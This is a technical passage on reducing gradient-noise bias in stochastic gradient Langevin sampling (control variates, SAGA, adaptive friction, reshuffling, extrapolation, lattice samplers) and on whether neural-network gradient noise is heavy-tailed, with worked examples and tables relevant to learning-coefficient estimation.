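The responses yᵢ cancel, which removes the additive noise. The remaining noise is proportional to the distance from ŵ and exists only because xᵢ² differs between data points. With standard Gaussian inputs, a million points, batches of 10 and a learning rate κ of 0.05, the posterior variance from plain SGLD is about 2,600 times too large. With the control variate at the mode, it is 3.1 percent too large, and discretization error accounts for 2.6 of those percentage points.

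The reference doesn't have to be exactly at the mode. If it is off by δ, the additive noise ratio in this example is κnδ²/m, which is κ/m times the squared distance from the mode, measured in posterior standard deviations. At κ = 0.05 and m = 10, a reference ten standard deviations from the mode gives a noise ratio of 0.5.

For more general models, Baker, Fearnhead and colleagues (2017), in *Control Variates for Stochastic Gradient MCMC*, bound the mean squared error of the gradient estimate by

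(Σ Lᵢ)² ‖w − ŵ‖²/m,

where Lᵢ limits how fast the gradient of data point i can change. The bound assumes that the sampler picks data points with probability proportional to Lᵢ, although their experiments pick them uniformly. The factor (Σ Lᵢ)² grows like n². In a posterior that concentrates around one point, the squared distance shrinks like 1/n, so the variance grows like n instead of n². With steps proportional to 1/n, the noise ratio then no longer grows with the dataset.

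### Does the total computation fall?

*The True Cost of SGLD* (Nagapetyan, Duncan and colleagues, 2017) compares the computation that different gradients require when the average of a function with bounded slope is estimated from the last states of many independent chains. The analysis assumes that −log π is strongly convex, where π is the target density. If the permitted error is about as large as the posterior's width, exact gradients and plain SGLD both require computation of order n log n. Changing the batch size does not help SGLD, because a smaller batch needs a proportionally smaller step. Control variates reduce the computation to order log n, not counting the search for the mode, which takes computation proportional to n. For permitted errors between 1/√n and 1/n, control variates reduce the computation by a factor of about n.

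Their simulations tested the result for plain SGLD. They varied the batch size and step size together to keep the computation constant, first in a one-parameter Gaussian model and then in a three-parameter logistic regression. For each dataset, from 1,000 to 100,000 points, the error stayed roughly the same.

Baker and colleagues measure the error of the whole distribution relative to the posterior's width. They show that the number of gradient evaluations needed for a fixed relative error stays bounded as n grows, if the reference point is within a constant multiple of 1/√n of the posterior mean and the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature stays bounded. Their bound increases in proportion to the squared distance between the reference point and the mean, but only logarithmically with a poor starting point.

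Preparation takes about two passes through the data, one of stochastic gradient descent to find ŵ and one to compute the full gradient there. The chain can start at ŵ, so the search replaces burn-in. Drawing S independent samples then takes computation of order n + S, compared with nS for plain SGLD or exact gradients.

Baker and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to Covertype, a dataset of 581,012 observations, using up to its full training portion. They also fitted a matrix factorization to 100,000 film ratings and a topic model to about 80,000 Wikipedia articles. In all three, the advantage of control variates over plain SGLD grew with the dataset. The matrix factorization and topic model don't satisfy the convexity assumption, so the benefit extends to models the theory doesn't cover. However, the experiments measure how quickly predictions on held-out data improve, which is weak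 evidence that the samples have the right spread.

The cost analysis that Majka and colleagues published in September 2026 favours plain minibatches once n exceeds about 1/δ, where δ is the permitted error. For smaller datasets, exact gradients are cheaper only if m/n < 1 − δn. Majka and colleagues checked this on a Gaussian posterior with δ = 0.001, counting the single-point gradients needed to estimate the average of sin w. With batches of 20, the counts were:

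| Data points n | Exact gradients | SGLD | Permitted error ÷ posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 57 million | 240 million | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 56 million | 36 million | 0.26 |
| 100,000 | 90 million | 700,000 | 2.6 |
| 10,000,000 | 6.9 billion | 400,000 | 26 |

The last column follows from the variances chosen for the model. SGLD saves a lot of computation only when the permitted error exceeds the posterior's standard deviation, and in that case the mode alone would be accurate enough. When the samples have to resolve the posterior, exact gradients need about as much computation as SGLD, or less. This agrees with the 2017 analysis.

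The two papers also disagree less about batch size than Majka and colleagues suggest, because their formula doesn't depend on batch size either when batches are much smaller than both n and 1/δ. They derive the amount of computation SGLD needs from a bound on the distance between its path and the exact diffusion's path. This distance shrinks like √ε, while the bias of an average shrinks like ε, so their formula may overstate how many steps plain SGLD needs. Their analysis doesn't include control variates.

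### Moving the reference with the chain

A fixed reference works only while the chain stays near it. SVRG and SAGA, two methods from optimization, keep the reference up to date.

SVRG (stochastic variance-reduced gradient) periodically sets ŵ to the chain's current position and recomputes the full gradient there. If it does this every n/m steps, it computes n single-point gradients for each refresh and 2n for the steps between refreshes, three times as many in total as plain SGLD over the same number of steps. It stores only one extra copy of the parameters and one full gradient.

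SAGA instead keeps a table with the most recent gradient aᵢ of each data point. Its estimate is

Σ aᵢ + (n/m) Σ [gᵢ(w) − aᵢ],

again with the first sum over the whole dataset and the second over the batch. It then overwrites the table entries for the batch and updates their total. Once the table is full, SAGA needs no extra gradients, but the table holds one number per parameter for every data point. For a million data points and a network with 100 million parameters, that is 10¹⁴ numbers, or 400 terabytes at four bytes each. In linear and logistic regression, each gradient is a multiple of the input vector, so one number per data point is enough.

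The gradients in SAGA's table are about n/m steps old on average, which is a problem before the chain has converged. Baker and colleagues found that SAGA did better than a fixed reference on logistic regression but converged more slowly than plain SGLD on matrix factorization. On the topic model, all the methods got stuck near the same local mode. SAGA took the longest to escape, and its gradient estimate hardly changed while it was stuck. Baker and colleagues suggest starting SAGA closer to the mode, but this would require the optimization run that SAGA otherwise avoids.

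### Injecting less noise

Gradient noise adds (ε²/4)R(w) to the covariance of each step, where R(w) is the covariance matrix of the minibatch estimate ĝ(w) of ∇log π. If R is known, the algorithm can inject that much less noise:

w′ = w + (ε/2) ĝ(w) + √ε (I − (ε/4)R(w))^(1/2) ξ.

The total noise covariance is then εI, as with exact gradients. Vollmer and colleagues proposed such a correction, called modified SGLD. It removes the gradient-noise term from the first-order bias and leaves the discretization term, so the bias from gradient noise becomes second-order in ε.

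This correction is only possible if the noise ratio is below one in every direction. In the Gaussian example with 1,000 points and ε = 0.0001, it lowers the chain's variance from 1.15 to 1.03 times the posterior variance for batches of 200. With batches of 10, the noise ratio is 2.5, and even a chain with no injected noise has 2.6 times the posterior variance.

The other difficulty is estimating R. Sekkat and Stoltz point out that R usually has to be estimated again at every new parameter value, which can use up the computation that minibatches save. The estimate can be rough, because to first order only its average matters. An unbiased estimate from the current batch is therefore enough, provided it keeps the matrix under the square root positive. But R has d² entries, so for a large network it may be feasible to store little more than its diagonal.

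### A friction that absorbs unknown noise

Adaptive Langevin dynamics corrects for gradient noise without estimating its covariance. It builds on the version of Langevin dynamics in which the parameters have a momentum p. The gradient changes the momentum, friction slows it down and random kicks speed it up:

dw = p dt,
dp = ∇log π(w) dt − ζp dt + σ dB.

The samples have the right distribution if the friction ζ equals σ²/2, because each component of the momentum then has variance one. With minibatches and a time step h, a gradient estimate of variance V adds hV to the variance of the kicks per unit of time. The momentum becomes too large on average, and the samples spread too widely. (This h is not comparable with ε, because the momentum version moves through parameter space differently.)

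The adaptive method lets the friction change too, according to

dζ = (‖p‖² − d)/ν dt,

where d is the number of parameters and ν sets how slowly the friction reacts. If the momentum is too large, ζ rises until ‖p‖² again averages d. With the same gradient noise in every direction, ζ settles around (σ² + hV)/2, which is exactly the friction needed to offset both sources of noise. Nobody has to know V, and the only extra computation is the length of p. If the noise differs between directions but not between positions, a matrix of frictions can absorb it.

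Sekkat and Stoltz quantify the error that remains when the covariance R(w) changes with position. For momentum Langevin dynamics with fixed friction, exact gradients give a bias of order h², and minibatches add a bias proportional to h and to the root-mean-square size of R. In the adaptive version, the added bias is proportional to h and to the size of R's deviations from its posterior average, so a constant covariance leaves no bias of order h. They also propose making the friction depend on the parameters through a chosen set of functions, so that only the part of R these functions cannot reproduce causes bias. In their tests, the bias fell in proportion to how well the functions approximated R.

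Assuming a constant covariance is realistic when there is enough data to make the posterior a narrow Gaussian. Sekkat and Stoltz found that the covariance varied substantially in their mixture model, where the adaptive method reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it. A singular posterior doesn't narrow to a point, so more data doesn't solve the problem. Along the arm u = 0 of the regression model with output uvx, the noise variance is proportional to v². If v is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the root-mean-square deviation of v² from its average is two-thirds of the root-mean-square of v², so the thermostat removes only a third of the quantity that controls the bias.

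### Using every data point once per pass

Neural network training usually shuffles the data, splits it into n/m batches, uses each batch once and then shuffles again, rather than drawing each batch independently. *Random Reshuffling for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Shaw and Whalley, 2025) applies the same procedure to SGLD without changing the update. If the parameters stayed fixed for a whole pass, the gradient errors of the batches would add up to zero.

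They prove that with reshuffling, the number of steps needed to bring the Wasserstein-2 distance below δ grows like 1/δ. The theorem assumes that every batch's loss is strongly convex and that the curvature of the full loss changes smoothly. They compare this rate with the best bound then known for independent batches, which grows like 1/δ². Paulin and Whalley have since proved a 1/δ rate for independent batches whose gradient errors have finite fourth moments, so the theorem no longer shows an advantage for reshuffling in those cases.

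An exact calculation for a Gaussian posterior does show one. Let R now stand for the number of batches, n/m, and let h be the fraction of the distance to the mean that the chain covers in one step. With independent batches, gradient noise inflates the variance by a fraction of about Rh/2. With reshuffling, the fraction depends on the position within the pass and averages about (Rh)²/6 when Rh is small. (Shaw and Whalley's expansion has a 4 in place of the 6, but their exact formula gives 6.)

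For batches of 200 from 1,000 points with h = 0.05, gradient noise inflates the variance by 10 percent when each batch is drawn independently without replacement, and by 1 percent with reshuffling. With reshuffling, the inflation is 1.5 percent near the middle of a pass and less than 0.1 percent at the end, when the errors have nearly cancelled. Because the distribution changes within a pass, the chain has no single invariant distribution. Recording samples only at the ends of passes would remove almost all the gradient-noise error in this model, but would give only one sample per pass.

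The cancellation fails when the effect of the early batches fades before the chain reaches the late ones, which happens if Rh is above one. With batches of 10 and h = 0.05, Rh is 5, and reshuffling only lowers the variance from 3.6 to 2.8 times its true value. Under the 1/n rule with a fixed batch size, h stays constant while R grows with the dataset, so reshuffling eventually stops helping in the steep directions.

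Shaw and Whalley also ran logistic regressions on two real datasets, with 4,435 and 2,126 points, and a simulated one with 1,024. They measured error by comparing the sample average with the posterior mean from a long run of an accurate sampler. With reshuffling, the error fell at a higher order in the step size than with independent batches, and it oscillated within each pass. Reshuffling is also slightly faster per pass because it uses memory more efficiently.

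### Correcting the averages afterwards

Richardson–Romberg extrapolation cancels bias that is proportional to the step size. One chain is run at step size ε and another at ε/2, and the estimate is twice the second average minus the first. At a fixed batch size, the biases from discretization and gradient noise are both linear in ε to leading order, so extrapolation cancels the leading term of both. Nagapetyan and colleagues write that it removes discretization bias but leaves the bias from gradient noise unaffected, which their own variance formula contradicts.

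The next table shows results for the methods on the Gaussian example with 1,000 data points. Each entry is the estimated variance divided by the posterior variance.

| Method | m = 200, ε = 0.0001 | m = 10, ε = 0.0001 | m = 10, ε = 0.000005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SGLD | 1.15 | 3.59 | 1.13 |
| Control variate at the mode | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| Modified SGLD | 1.03 | impossible | 1.00 |
| Reshuffling, averaged over a pass | 1.04 | 2.78 | 1.01 |
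| Extrapolation from ε and ε/2 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Control variates work unusually well in this example because every data point has the same curvature, so no gradient noise remains after the subtraction. Extrapolation also works well here because the variance is almost exactly linear in ε. Extrapolation produces a corrected average but no corrected samples, and it amplifies random error. If the two chains are independent and cover the same diffusion time, the variance of the result is about five times that of a single chain's average.

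Control variates can also reduce random error in the output. Baker and colleagues add a multiple of the gradient estimate, aᵀĝ(w), to each recorded value f(w), and choose a to minimize the variance of the result. The average of ∇log π is zero under the posterior, so the addition doesn't change the true average. But it doesn't remove SGLD's bias. The average gradient is zero in any stationary chain, even one with the wrong distribution, so the adjusted average converges to the same biased value. They greatly reduced variance on logistic regression and matrix factorization. This linear adjustment wouldn't reduce the variance when f is a quadratic loss around a minimum, because the loss is symmetric and the gradient changes sign across the minimum.

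### The trained network as a reference point

The trained parameter w*, where an LLC chain starts, is a natural reference point. One pass through the data gives the full gradient there. This gradient is rarely exactly zero in a trained network, and leaving it out of the estimate would effectively add a linear term to the loss the chain samples from. If training used dropout or random changes to the inputs and the sampler keeps them, both gradients in each difference must use the same random choices.

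The regression model with output uvx shows how far from the reference point w* the control variate stays useful. With the same data as before and w* at u = 0, v = 1, the gradient of one example in the u direction is −vxᵢyᵢ along the valley u = 0. Subtracting its value at w* leaves −(v − 1)xᵢyᵢ, so the variance changes from v² to (v − 1)². The subtraction also doubles the number of gradients computed per step. Doubling the batch size instead would take the same computation and halve the variance, so the control variate is better only when v is between about 0.59 and 3.4.

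The control variate works very well in a short chain. With nβ = 72,000, ε = 10⁻⁷ and batches of 500, the noise ratio in the u direction at w* is 0.26 without it. After 50,000 steps, when the injected noise has moved v by about 0.07, the control variate reduces the ratio to about 0.001.

If a chain runs long enough to explore the whole valley, the subtraction increases the noise instead of reducing it. With γ = 1, the localized target puts much of its probability near v = 0, where the valley is widest. Plain minibatch gradients are almost noiseless there, but the subtraction adds noise from the distant reference. Averaged over the target, the noise ratio in the u direction rises from about 0.09 to 0.24. Refreshing the reference, as SVRG does, solves this problem. A refresh every 50,000 steps adds 2 percent to the computation, because those steps need 50 million single-point gradients and the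 refresh needs one million.

If w* were at the origin, the most singular point of this model, every example's gradient would be zero there and the control variate would have no effect. The number of parameters also matters, because the bound of Baker and colleagues grows with the square of the distance from w*. In a network with 100 million parameters, moving each one randomly by 0.07 gives a total distance of about 700. None of their experiments used a neural network. Researchers have to measure, for each network, whether the gradients of individual examples are still similar that far from w*.

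Reshuffling does not require a reference point. Shaw and Whalley expect their proof to extend to the single shuffle that Lau and colleagues use, but with a worse dependence on the number of batches. With a million data points and the settings above, a pass has 2,000 batches and Rh is about 7 times the curvature of the average loss, so the errors cancel only in directions where that curvature is well below 0.14.

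One can also extrapolate the LLC estimate directly. The chain at ε/2 must take twice as many steps as the chain at ε, and the two burn-in periods must cover the same diffusion time. Otherwise the estimates also differ because one chain has moved farther from w*, and the extrapolation magnifies that difference as if it were step-size bias.

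## Does it matter that gradient noise is not Gaussian?

To first order in the step size, gradient noise biases SGLD only through its covariance. Noise that is usually moderate therefore causes the same first-order bias as noise that is usually tiny but occasionally enormous, if the two have the same covariance. But the shape of the noise distribution affects how small the step size must be for this approximation to be accurate, and researchers have disagreed since 2019 about that shape in neural networks.

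### Three different claims

The weakest claim is that gradient noise isn't Gaussian, which is true if the noise is merely skewed. A stronger claim is that the noise has heavy tails, which usually means that the probability of an error larger than x falls only like x^(−α), where α is the tail index. The strongest claim is that the noise has infinite variance. This requires α to be below 2, because moments of order below α are finite and those above it are infinite. Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, for example, has heavy tails (α = 5) but finite variance.

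At a fixed parameter, minibatch gradient noise from a finite dataset has finite variance. There are at most nᵐ ways to draw a batch of m points from n, so the minibatch gradient takes finitely many values and all its moments exist. In *On the Noisy Gradient Descent that Generalizes as SGD*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2020) write the noise as a matrix of single-point gradients multiplied by a random vector that records which points are in the batch. The covariance of that vector has a simple formula and is always finite. They conclude that the noise belongs to a separate class from both Gaussian and infinite-variance noise.

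Wu, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics*, extend the argument to an unlimited supply of data. They show layer by layer that the gradients have finite variance if the inputs have finite fourth moments and the activation functions have bounded slope. The central limit theorem makes the average of many independent terms approximately Gaussian, and they attribute the apparent heavy tails to batches too small for this approximation to hold. The Berry–Esseen theorem bounds the average's distance from a Gaussian by a constant times √(kurtosis/m), where m is the batch size and kurtosis is the fourth moment of a single point's centred gradient divided by its squared variance (3 for a Gaussian).

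A finite kurtosis can still be huge. If one data point in a million has a nonzero gradient in some direction and all the others have none, the kurtosis is about a million. The Berry–Esseen bound is then uninformative until the batch is larger than the dataset.

### The tail-index dispute

The claim of infinite variance became prominent with Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019), in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*. They modelled the noise with α-stable distributions, for which the sum of K independent copies has the same shape as one copy but is K^(1/α) times as wide. The Gaussian is the case α = 2, where the factor is √K. When α is below 2, the variance is infinite and SGD would make occasional large jumps. They used these jumps to explain why SGD seems to end up in wide minima.

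Their estimator compares the typical size of single values with the typical size of sums of K₁ values:

1/α̂ = (average of log|sum| − average of log|single value|) / log K₁.

They trained fully connected and convolutional networks on standard image datasets. At regular intervals they split the training data into disjoint batches, subtracted the full gradient from each batch gradient, and joined the coordinates of all the errors into one list. On CIFAR-10, the estimated index was 1.1 to 1.2 for fully connected networks and 1.0 to 1.1 for convolutional networks large enough to perform well. The index barely changed with the batch size, which they took as evidence that the noise wasn't approaching a Gaussian.

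Pooling the coordinates can produce this result from Gaussian noise. Suppose every coordinate is an independent Gaussian, with standard deviation 1 for a random 1 percent of them and 0.001 for the rest. The few wide coordinates determine the size of a sum of 10,000 values, but a typical single value is tiny. The formula then gives an index of about 1.0 instead of 2. A larger batch shrinks every coordinate by the same factor, so it doesn't change the estimate at a given K₁. Correlation between coordinates can also lower the index. If all the coordinates in a sum are equal, the formula gives exactly 1.

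In *Non-Gaussianity of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, Panigrahi, Goyal and colleagues (2019) objected that the estimator assumes a stable distribution and independent, identically distributed coordinates. They drew 1,000 batches at each of many points in training, projected the gradient errors onto 1,000 random directions and applied two standard tests of normality. For ResNet18, an image classifier, the noise passed throughout training with batches of 4,096, passed early but failed later with batches of 256, and failed throughout with batches of 32. Stable noise with infinite variance would have failed at every batch size. However, a random direction mixes nearly all the coordinates, which itself makes the projection look more Gaussian, so the tests can miss non-Gaussian noise in particular directions.

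Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients*, tested variation across parameters separately from variation across minibatches. They held the parameters of a small network fixed and recorded 5,000 gradients, each from a minibatch of 100 examples. For a randomly initialized network with 62,006 parameters on CIFAR-10, the coordinates within one gradient were consistent with a power law in 82 percent of minibatches and with a Gaussian in 0.3 percent. Across minibatches, the gradients of a single parameter were consistent with a Gaussian for 67 percent of parameters and with a power law for none. After training, that Gaussian share was 57 percent.

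The spread across coordinates arises because some parameters have much noisier gradients than others, which is a property of the covariance. Only the variation across batches affects whether the chain makes rare large jumps. Pooling mixed these two kinds of variation in the 2019 test. Şimşekli and colleagues did subtract the full gradient, however, so Xie and colleagues go too far in writing that the test never examined true gradient noise. A parameter with Gaussian noise would pass Xie and colleagues' test about 95 percent of the time. The shares that passed stayed below that level even with batches of 1,000, so many parameters have noise that is neither Gaussian nor a power law.

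*Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) estimated the tail index from the largest 1 percent of noise values, without assuming a stable distribution. In three image-classification tasks, the estimates were mostly above 10 and almost never below 2. The evidence for image classifiers therefore supports non-Gaussian noise at small and moderate batch sizes, but not infinite variance.

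### Measurements in language models

Three studies from 2026 again report low tail indices, this time in language models. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* applied the 2019 method to nanoGPT, a small language model, during training on web text and found heavy tails. *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* estimated the index separately for each weight matrix of a 287-million-parameter model and found values between 1.18 and 1.27 for one type of matrix. Separating the matrices removes some differences in scale but still pools the coordinates within each matrix, so the objection to pooling applies to both studies. *Free Heavy-Tailed Lunch for Muon* trained a 70-million-parameter model from scratch and found results consistent with an index of about 1.5.

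Sahin, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise*, avoid pooling by recording the length of each batch's whole error vector. They fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-4B on 4,957 science questions in batches of four. Halfway through fine-tuning, the histogram of lengths had a long right tail resembling that of a synthetic distribution with infinite variance. The true variance at that point is finite because the dataset is finite. The resemblance, which was judged by eye, shows that some batches have far larger errors than most.

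This is likely because the model already answers most questions confidently, so a few difficult examples produce most of the gradient. The same may be true of a trained network at the start of an LLC chain, though LLC runs often use batches of hundreds, which average out much of the effect. Sahin and colleagues also found that the average error grew with distance from the final parameters, and the nanoGPT study found that the size of the noise grew in proportion to the gradient. Noise that changes with position can produce heavy tails along the path of a chain even when the noise at each position has light tails.

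### Heavy tails along the path

*Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) demonstrates this with SGD on a one-parameter linear regression:

w′ = (1 − ½x²)w − ½xy,

where x and y are fresh standard Gaussian numbers at every step and ½ is the learning rate. A step with |x| above 2 increases the effect of the current position instead of reducing it. This happens in about 5 percent of steps, and several such steps close together send w far from zero. The tail index of the long-run distribution is the positive number α for which the average of |1 − ½x²|^α equals one, or about 2.9. The iterates therefore have finite variance but an infinite fourth moment, although neither x nor y has heavy tails. In a run of ten million steps a power law fitted best by eye, but a statistical test couldn't rule out a lognormal distribution.

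The tail index depends largely on the learning rate. At a learning rate of 2/3, the index falls to 2 and the variance becomes infinite. At 0.05, the same equation gives an index of about 35, too high for a real run to show heavy tails. With a fixed dataset, the heavy tails can disappear. At a learning rate of 0.05, a data point can push w outward only if |x| exceeds 6.3, and a million standard Gaussian inputs will almost certainly contain no such value, so every step pulls the chain inward. SGLD's injected noise doesn't change this, because its tails are Gaussian.

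*Emergence of heavy tails in homogenized stochastic gradient descent* (2024) compared candidate distributions for SGD's iterates. Student's t-distribution fitted very well, while the best-fitting α-stable distribution had tails that were much too heavy, so heavy-tailed iterates are not evidence for α-stable gradient noise.

### How batch noise merges with injected noise

The consistency theorem for decreasing step sizes requires bounds on the moments of the gradient noise, but the noise need not be Gaussian. With a fixed step size, averaging gradients within a batch and injecting noise both bring the total noise closer to Gaussian.

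Das, Nagaraj and Raj (2022) use these two facts in *Utilising the CLT Structure in Stochastic Gradient based Sampling*. Their analysis depends on how well a step's gradient error can be predicted from the step's start and end points. If the injected noise is much larger than the error, the end point contains little information about the error, which then acts almost like extra injected noise. In one dimension with Gaussian errors, the predictable share of the error's variance is r/(1 + r), where r is the noise ratio, so it is one ninth at r = 0.125. Only this predictable part appears in their bound as an error in the drift. They prove a similar estimate for non-Gaussian errors, provided each batch averages independent gradients without heavy tails.

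The resulting bound is on the relative entropy (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the chain's distribution and the target, a measure of how easily samples can tell the two apart. Up to constants that depend on the target and the noise, after K steps

relative entropy ≤ e^(−cεK) × (initial value) + ε × (d + d/m + d²/m²).

The bound doesn't grow with the length of the run. It assumes a log-Sobolev inequality instead of convexity, so it allows some targets with several peaks. Under this inequality, the exact diffusion approaches the target exponentially fast. Batches of order √d, where d is the number of parameters, are enough to keep the gradient-noise terms comparable with the discretization term. For a network with 100 million parameters, √d is 10,000, though the constants matter as much as the exponent.

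A second theorem compares the whole path of SGLD with the path of the exact-gradient chain. Over K steps, the relative entropy between them has a term of order ε²K/m² and a smaller one of order ε³K/m⁴, ignoring logarithms. A one-dimensional calculation shows where both terms come from. The extra variance adds about r²/4 to the relative entropy at each step. If the gradient of a single data point has skewness s, the non-Gaussian shape of the batch error adds about r³s²/(12m). With r = 0.25, batches of 500 and a large skewness of 10, the shape contributes less than 2 percent as much as the extra variance.

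Both theorems assume that gradient errors grow no faster than linearly with distance, which excludes the regression model with output uvx.

If batch noise acts like extra Gaussian noise, the algorithm can inject less noise to compensate. Vollmer and colleagues' modified SGLD does this with a matrix square root. Das and colleagues analyse a cheaper version, covariance-corrected SGLD:

w′ = w + (ε/2) ĝ(w) + √ε (I − (ε/8) R̂(w)) ξ,

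R̂(w) = (1/(2m²)) Σ (aⱼ − bⱼ)(aⱼ − bⱼ)ᵀ.

Here ĝ is the minibatch estimate of ∇log π, and aⱼ and bⱼ are m pairs of single-point estimates from a fresh batch. The average of R̂ is exactly the covariance of ĝ. Computing R̂ξ takes one inner product per pair and never requires forming the d² entries of R̂, which removes the storage problem that otherwise limits such corrections in large networks. It does require the gradients of individual data points, and standard training code usually returns only their sum.

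In the Gaussian example with batches of 200, the correction reduces the excess variance due to gradient noise from 12.5 percent to about 0.4 percent. Some remains because I − (ε/8)R̂ only approximates the square root. For the whole path, the leading term of Das and colleagues' bound falls from ε²K/m² to ε²K/m³.

Each corrected step uses 3m gradients, so it should be compared with plain SGLD using batches three times as large. For Gaussian gradients in one dimension and a small noise ratio, the corrected chain stays closer to the exact-gradient chain than plain SGLD does once m exceeds about 18. The correction requires a noise ratio below one, and the algorithm switches it off wherever a single gradient error could be too large.

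### Rare, very large gradients

The central limit argument fails when a few very large errors account for most of the variance. In October 2026, Paulin and Whalley constructed an example to test whether a bound on the variance alone could guarantee a bias proportional to ε. The target is a standard Gaussian, and the gradient error is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise σ/√p or −σ/√p with equal probability. As p decreases, nonzero errors become rarer and larger, so the variance stays at σ² while the fourth moment, σ⁴/p, grows.

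Because the target is Gaussian, each error adds a term to the chain's position, and that term is then multiplied by 1 − ε/2 at each step. In the long run, the position is therefore the sum of two independent parts. The first has the distribution of the exact-gradient chain, a Gaussian with variance 1/(1 − ε/4). The second is the accumulated effect of past spikes, and its variance is εσ²/(4 − ε) for any value of p.

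As p tends to zero, the spikes become so rare that the chain almost always behaves as if its gradients were exact. But its Wasserstein-2 distance to the exact-gradient chain tends to √(εσ²/(4 − ε)), or about σ√ε/2, because the distance depends on the squared length of the rare excursions. With σ = 2 and ε = 0.01, this limit is 0.1, whereas Gaussian gradient noise with the same variance gives a distance of only 0.005. Since the limit shrinks only like √ε, no single constant multiple of ε bounds the distance for all p.

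For any fixed p, the distance does become proportional to ε at small enough steps. Paulin and Whalley's general bound switches from scaling as √ε to scaling as ε at ε = 16p/σ², which is 4 × 10⁻⁸ when p = 10⁻⁸ and σ = 2. Around that step size, one spike moves the chain about as far as one draw of injected noise. At larger steps, the injected noise is too narrow to hide a spike.

The difference grows with dimension. If d coordinates have independent spikes and the step size is proportional to 1/√d, the worst-case distance grows like d^(1/4), but it stays bounded under Gaussian noise of the same covariance.

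This result describes the invariant distribution, and a real run may never show the bias. With p = 10⁻⁸, σ = 2 and ε = 0.01, a spike throws the chain 100 standard deviations from the centre, and the chain needs about 900 steps to return. But a run of a million steps has only a 1 percent chance of containing a spike. Even in the long run, averages of functions with bounded slope are hardly affected, because the chain spends only about one step in 100,000 on these excursions. The long-run average of w² is as wrong as it would be with Gaussian noise, since it depends on the noise only through its variance. Most finite runs would show none of that error, and the rare run with a spike would greatly overstate it.

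An outlier in a dataset produces milder spikes. With a million data points and batches of m = 500, a given point appears in about one batch in 2,000, or 25 times in a run of 50,000 steps. With nβ = 72,000 and ε = 10⁻⁷, each appearance of a point whose gradient in some direction is g moves the chain by (ε/2)(nβ/m)g = 7.2 × 10⁻⁶ g. The injected noise has standard deviation 3.2 × 10⁻⁴, so g would have to be about 44 for one appearance to move the chain by that much. Comparing the largest single-point gradients with this threshold is a more direct check for a sampler than estimating a tail index.

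### Samplers that limit large gradients

Sahin and colleagues replace the usual average with an estimate that limits the effect of outliers. They compute four independent gradient estimates, take the geometric median of the first three as a centre, and move from there towards the fourth by at most a set distance. If the fourth lies within that distance, they use it unchanged. They prove convergence even for noise with infinite variance, but they measure it in relative Fisher information, which can be small even when the chain gives separate peaks the wrong weights. In a two-dimensional test with infinite-variance noise, plain SGLD diverged while their method closely followed the exact-gradient chain. Their language-model experiments used the optimizer AdamW instead of the step-size rule they analysed, so the theorem doesn't cover those experiments.

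*Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation* limits the whole step instead. At each step every coordinate moves by exactly √ε, up or down. The probability of moving up is

½ + (√ε/4) ĝᵢ(w),

where ĝᵢ is the minibatch estimate of the i-th coordinate of ∇log π. The average move is (ε/2)ĝᵢ and the average squared move is ε, as in Langevin sampling for small steps. A huge gradient can make the direction certain but can't make the step longer.

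This design also removes much of the ordinary gradient noise. Since the probability is linear in ĝᵢ, its average over batches equals the probability the full gradient would give. In one dimension, minibatches therefore have no effect on the chain's distribution. For a one-dimensional Gaussian target, the discretization error in the variance also vanishes.

In several dimensions the batch still matters, because it affects all the coordinates at once and so correlates their moves. If two coordinates have identical gradient errors, each with noise ratio r, SGLD multiplies the variance of a step along their shared direction by 1 + 2r and leaves the variance in the perpendicular direction unchanged. The lattice sampler multiplies these two variances by 1 + r and 1 − r. With d identical errors, the factors along the shared direction are 1 + dr for SGLD and 1 + (d − 1)r for the lattice sampler,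 so the lattice sampler's advantage nearly disappears when many parameters have strongly correlated noise.

The formula gives a valid probability only if |ĝᵢ| is at most 2/√ε. The implementation clips larger values, which can bias the average move. When the full gradient is zero, the limit is 1/√r standard deviations of the gradient noise. Clipping therefore begins at 2.8 standard deviations when r = 0.125, and at r = 2.5 it affects about half of all gradients if the noise is Gaussian. Like covariance correction, the lattice sampler removes noise accurately only when the noise ratio is well below one. At higher ratios it remains stable but can become biased.

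The paper compares it with SGLD and with a version of SGLD that clips each coordinate of the drift. The comparison uses a linear regression with 1,000 data points and 20 parameters, for which the exact posterior is available. The table gives the relative entropy between the posterior and a Gaussian fitted to the samples, for step sizes that start at ε = 0.002 and then shrink. Random variation alone produces a relative entropy of about 0.055.

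| Batch size | SGLD | Lattice sampler | Clipped SGLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 19.9 | 6.1 | 18.2 |
| 32 | 2.4 | 0.73 | 3.5 |
| 128 | 0.32 | 0.074 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.060 |

The lattice sampler does clearly better with small batches, but with batches of 8 its samples are still far from the posterior. The results for a logistic regression on 569 medical records are more mixed. With single-point batches and the largest step size, SGLD failed completely while the lattice sampler stayed finite. But at the middle step size, SGLD was more accurate for every batch size from 8 to 64, which contradicts the paper's statement that the lattice sampler consistently outperformed it.

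The paper's heavy-tailed test adds α-stable noise with index 1.5 to the exact gradient of a one-dimensional target with several peaks. As the noise grows, SGLD soon fails but the lattice sampler remains stable. One dimension is the most favourable case for the lattice sampler because the noise can't be correlated across coordinates.

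## How far does gradient noise shift an estimated learning coefficient?

The LLC estimate is the average excess loss Lₙ(w) − Lₙ(w*) along the chain, multiplied by nβ. Gradient noise spreads the chain too widely. On a bowl-shaped loss, this makes the average loss along the chain too high, and therefore the estimate too. To isolate this effect, suppose we compute the loss on all the data at every parameter the chain visits, so that the only error comes from where the chain goes.

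### The shift for a quadratic loss

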